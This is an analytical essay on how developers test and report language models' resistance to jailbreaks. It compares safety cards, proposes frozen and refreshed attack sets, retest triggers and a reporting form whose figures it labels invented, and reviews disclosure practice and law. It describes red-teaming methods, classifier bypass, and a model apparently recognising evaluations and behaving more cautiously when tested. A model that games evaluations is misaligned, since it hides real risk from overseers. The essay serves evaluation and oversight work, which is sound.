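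A failure rate for Mythos mostly measures the model's own refusals, while a rate for Fable also measures the classifiers. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests for the previous version on Mythos 5.1. Those results can help detect changes in the model but probably overstate how often the public version fails in cybersecurity and biology.

OpenAI presented jailbreak tests differently in its September, October and November cards, which makes it hard to follow a single measure across them. The September card, for GPT-6 Astra, lists separate tests for static and multi-turn attacks. The October card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists only a multi-turn test under jailbreaks. The November card covers jailbreaks in two places in its chapter on safeguards.

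OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported different measures. In October OpenAI reported how often its models withstood multi-turn attacks at several attack budgets. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every budget, according to a Chinese news report, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Results at several budgets can reveal reversals like the one Ehghaghi and colleagues found. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that testers had found no jailbreak of critical severity. This result is closer to what a government would want to know, but it depends on how hard the testers looked.

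Reasoning settings are another difference to check. In its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest settings, since most use happens there, and the ability tests at the highest. Running safety tests at the lowest settings is reasonable for estimating everyday risk, but attackers can choose the setting, and Cisco's results for Grok and those of Yang and colleagues suggest that more reasoning can either raise or lower resistance. Testing safety at both the lowest and highest settings would account for that choice.

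GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that jailbreak resistance then regressed in the GPT-6.2 models, and that the company adjusted when those models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz describes the problem as partly mitigated. Together with the probable decline from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, this suggests that regressions are an ordinary risk of updating a model, even for the two developers with the strongest results.

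None of this shows whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to jailbreak. Gray Swan runs its own tests on several companies' models, so its tracker is a better basis for comparison.

### Separating changes in the model from changes in attacks

To track jailbreak resistance over time, a developer needs one fixed set of attacks and another that it updates as attackers' methods change. It also needs to test the old and new model versions under the same conditions.

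Testers use the frozen set to detect regressions. For static attacks, they keep the exact prompts. An adaptive attack has no fixed prompts, so they keep the attacking program, including the attacker model, its instructions and its limits on turns and retries. The attacker and judge should be models that the testers have downloaded, because a silent update to a commercial model behind an alias could change the test itself.

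A worse result on the frozen set is good evidence of a problem, but a better result is weaker evidence of progress because the developer may have trained on similar attacks. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) gives the security vendor 0DIN's counts of working jailbreaks, which fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. This fits the trend of newer models resisting older attacks. But the June suspension cut short the testing of Fable 5, so Hall calls 11 a minimum. The counts also can't be compared without the number of jailbreaks tried on each model.

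Models may also learn to recognise a test. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves more cautiously when it recognises an old test, its score will improve even though it is no more resistant to real attacks.

The refreshed set deals with part of this. Before each major test, testers add attacks from recent competitions, bug reports and newer attacker models. They then run these on the old version as well as the new one. Write *r*(*M*, *A*) for the failure rate of model *M* against attacks *A*. The change between two published rates has two parts:

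*r*(new, current) − *r*(old, earlier) = [*r*(new, current) − *r*(old, current)] + [*r*(old, current) − *r*(old, earlier)].

The first bracket is the change due to the model, measured with current attacks, and the second is the change due to better attacks, measured on the old model. Suppose the old version failed 4% of the time last year and the new one fails 9% of the time this year. If the old version fails 7% of the time against this year's attacks, the model accounts for 2 percentage points of the rise and better attacks account for 3. Without retesting the old version, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from each, which is why the change of attacker made Franco's comparison of the two Fable models hard to interpret.

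Retesting the old model alongside the new one also guards against smaller changes in a test. In OpenAI's October results, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.954 for handling severe biology requests safely, and GPT-6 Sol scored 0.980. In an earlier OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol was unsafe on about 5.7% of such requests, equivalent to a score of about 0.943. The requests, the model or the scoring may have changed in between. GPT-6 Sol's gain would be 3.7 percentage points measured against the earlier figure, but it is 2.6 in the side-by-side results.

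Each part of the design supports a different comparison:

| Comparison | What stays the same | What a difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions, frozen attacks | Attacks and judge | Regression or progress on known attacks |
| Old and new versions, refreshed attacks | Attacks and judge | Change in resistance to current attacks |
| Old version, earlier and current attacks | Model and judge | Improvement in the attacks |
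| One version, with a safeguard on and off | Model, attacks and judge | Protection from that safeguard |

The design fails if nobody can still run the old version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, although Amazon's cloud planned to keep it until September. Developers could keep retired models available to testers for a year or two. Outside testers can also include a downloadable model in every round, since their copy never changes. If that model's failure rate rises, the attacks have probably become stronger.

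Running both versions on the same requests makes smaller changes detectable. Suppose testers try 300 requests on each version. The old version gives harmful help on 33 of them (11%) and the new one on 45 (15%). If the testers treat these as unrelated samples, the 4-point rise has a margin of about ±5.4 points and could be chance. But suppose 25 requests succeeded on both versions, 8 only on the old one and 20 only on the new one. With *b* requests that succeeded only on the new version, *c* only on the old one and *n* in total, the margin is

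1.96 √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

This gives ±3.4 points, so the rise is unlikely to be chance.

### When to retest

Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger. A capability trigger requires the developer to repeat the full safety evaluation when a change makes the model much more capable, gives it a new dangerous ability or significantly changes its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts. A drift trigger requires the developer to update its documentation when the model's answers to a large set of prompts have changed by more than a set limit. A component trigger requires the developer to disclose, within a fixed time, a change to anything around the model, such as a classifier, standing instructions or tools.

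For jailbreak resistance, a developer that changes a classifier should do more than disclose the change, because only testing can show whether refusals have changed significantly. The developer should run the frozen set after every change to the model, classifiers or default settings, and run the full test if the result gets worse. The frozen set is practical to run this often if it contains a few hundred requests and needs no human testers.

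Testers should compare each update with the last fully tested version, not the previous update. If they flag only increases of 3 points or more, ten updates that each add 1 point could raise the failure rate by 10 points without being flagged. Frequent testing also has a drawback, because a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm will produce two or three a year. Testers should therefore repeat a bad result before delaying a release. Outside testers often don't learn of updates, so they need to retest on a schedule.

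Retesting needn't take long. SecureBio received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and reported its first findings, including the missing biology refusals, four days later. OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later.

### A report form

STREAM is an existing standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used it to compare what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included in and omitted from three model reports. Jailbreak tests need their own form because their results depend heavily on the attacker. The form below is filled in for an imaginary model, and **all its numbers are invented**. An attempt is one conversation.

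| Field | Invented example | Work that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Model X 3.2, version of 3 November; tested 9–13 November through the public developer service | Abraham and Bucknall |
| Safeguards and settings | Input and output classifiers on; account monitoring not tested; default reasoning | SecureBio; Conley and Chang |
| Requests | 300, with 50 in each of six categories; two people checked each against the developer's policy | Chouldechova and colleagues |
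| Attacks | Adaptive persuasion and role-play by a fixed, downloadable attacker model | Franco |
| Turns and retries | Up to 5 turns; 10 conversations per request; no deleted turns | Zhang and colleagues; Novikova and colleagues |
| Rate per attempt | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| Rate per request | 45 of 300 (15.0%) within 10 attempts | Hagendorff and colleagues |
| Rate by turn | Conversations with a harmful reply by turns 1 to 5: 0.4%, 1.1%, 1.9%, 2.6%, 3.0% | Sheoran and Hao |
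| 95% interval | Per attempt, 1.9% to 4.1%, allowing for repeated requests; per request, 11.0% to 19.0% | Miller |
| Judge error | Missed 6 of 60 harmful conversations; flagged 5 of 1,000 harmless ones | Maple and colleagues |
| Over-refusal | 6 of 300 harmless requests (2.0%); 15 of 300 in role-play form (5.0%) | Cunningham and colleagues; Maple and colleagues |
| Worst category | Fraud, 16 of 50 requests (32%) | Franco |
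| Cost | $1,800 in total, or $20 per successful attempt | FAR.AI; Ehghaghi and colleagues |
| Change since last test | Version 3.1, rerun with the same requests, attacker and judge: 33 of 300; rise of 4.0 points (0.6 to 7.4) | Franco; Miller |

The safeguards field also determines what kind of conclusion a test supports. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) distinguishes between evaluating an underlying model, a configured system, a set of safeguards and the effect of AI access on what people can do. The example test covers a configured system, so it doesn't show how well Model X would refuse if someone bypassed the classifiers.

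Many researchers leave out the intervals. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the example, treating all 3,000 conversations as independent would give a margin of ±0.6 points, but the correct margin is ±1.1 because some requests succeeded several times.

The judge's errors can distort the rate per request more than the rate per attempt. If the judge misses 10% of harmful conversations and flags 0.5% of harmless ones, the true rate per attempt is about 2.8%, close to the measured 3.0%. But about 15 of the 90 recorded successes would be false alarms. If each fell on a different request that the model had otherwise resisted, they would account for a third of the 45 requests. People could read all 90 conversations in a day or two and remove most of this error.

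A developer would be most interested in the change since the last test. Cisco's proposed release check has a similar purpose, but this form gives the interval alongside the change, so nobody has to choose one threshold for every test. A developer might reasonably hold this release and look at fraud first. The form doesn't cover expert searches, so a developer with a powerful model should also report how many hours experts spent looking for a universal jailbreak and what they found.

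### Openness and its risks

Most of this form would be of little practical use to attackers, including the number of turns, the interval and the judge's error rate. The worst category suggests where to look, but anyone can find weak subjects by trying a few requests in each. The attack prompts and harmful replies are dangerous to publish, and readers can interpret the results without them.

Secrecy also protects the test. SecureBio's evaluations contain canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that help reveal when test material has leaked. For its private tests, SecureBio gives developers only summary results, withholds the scoring information and forbids them to train on the tests. A tester could also publish a hash of a secret test set so that readers can later confirm the set hasn't changed.

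Safety does not always justify withholding test methods. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that developers often publish very little about how they test for biological risks. The danger of spreading harmful information may be part of the reason, but Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to be the full reason.

The timing of publication deserves more care than most of the form's contents. If a developer announces that a new version is easy to jailbreak before fixing it, the announcement will attract attackers. The developer could instead tell a government tester at once and publish the result after the fix or a fixed period, as under the disclosure rules that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for outside researchers.

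Outsiders also need permission to test. Six of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* have terms that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on helping a competitor. Cohere earned the highest percentage of the points available to it, yet its terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing for research, auditing or public oversight, on conditions such as open methods and notice to the company. Such protection would help most with regressions that a developer has missed or would prefer not to publish.

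### GovAI's proposed standard

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for the area where developers have invested most in safeguards. Under the first two, developers would test safeguards on shared benchmarks, with results for each category of biological risk and false-positive rates on harmless prompts. They would also report how easily people can get around the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do, because some jailbreaks barely reduce the quality of a model's answers.

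The third recommendation is to assess each major deployment separately, since a company may offer the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would then each need a report, and a version sold through another company's cloud might need one too.

Under the next two recommendations, developers would specify how their safeguards must become stronger as a model becomes more useful for biological misuse, even within one formal risk level. A 1% failure rate might be acceptable for a model that adds little to a textbook but not for one that could guide a novice through difficult laboratory work. Developers would also report how they reassess the safeguards after new findings. The final two recommendations would give vetted researchers access to more capable versions, with extra oversight if the developer relaxes the model's own restrictions.

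GovAI acknowledges that current tests mostly cover safeguards in the model and leave out others, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It also sketches a way to combine results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. A level would be easier for officials to use than a dozen figures, but it could hide a serious weakness behind good results elsewhere, as Cisco's average of single-turn and multi-turn scores does. Publishing the separate results alongside the level would avoid this.

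### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most relevant duties. According to Abraham and Bucknall, it requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and disclose certain information, and it imposes monitoring duties after release. For models the Act classes as posing systemic risk, Article 55, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers to evaluate the model and to conduct and document adversarial testing, which includes trying to jailbreak it. A code of practice explains in more detail how developers can meet these duties.

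California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks in it. The Act doesn't prescribe a method for measuring jailbreak resistance.

The European rules use terms such as "material change" without clearly defining when an update requires disclosure or a new evaluation. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold for substantial modification based on the amount of computation used, but it applies mainly to further training. A developer could remove a classifier that blocks most biology jailbreaks without doing any training.
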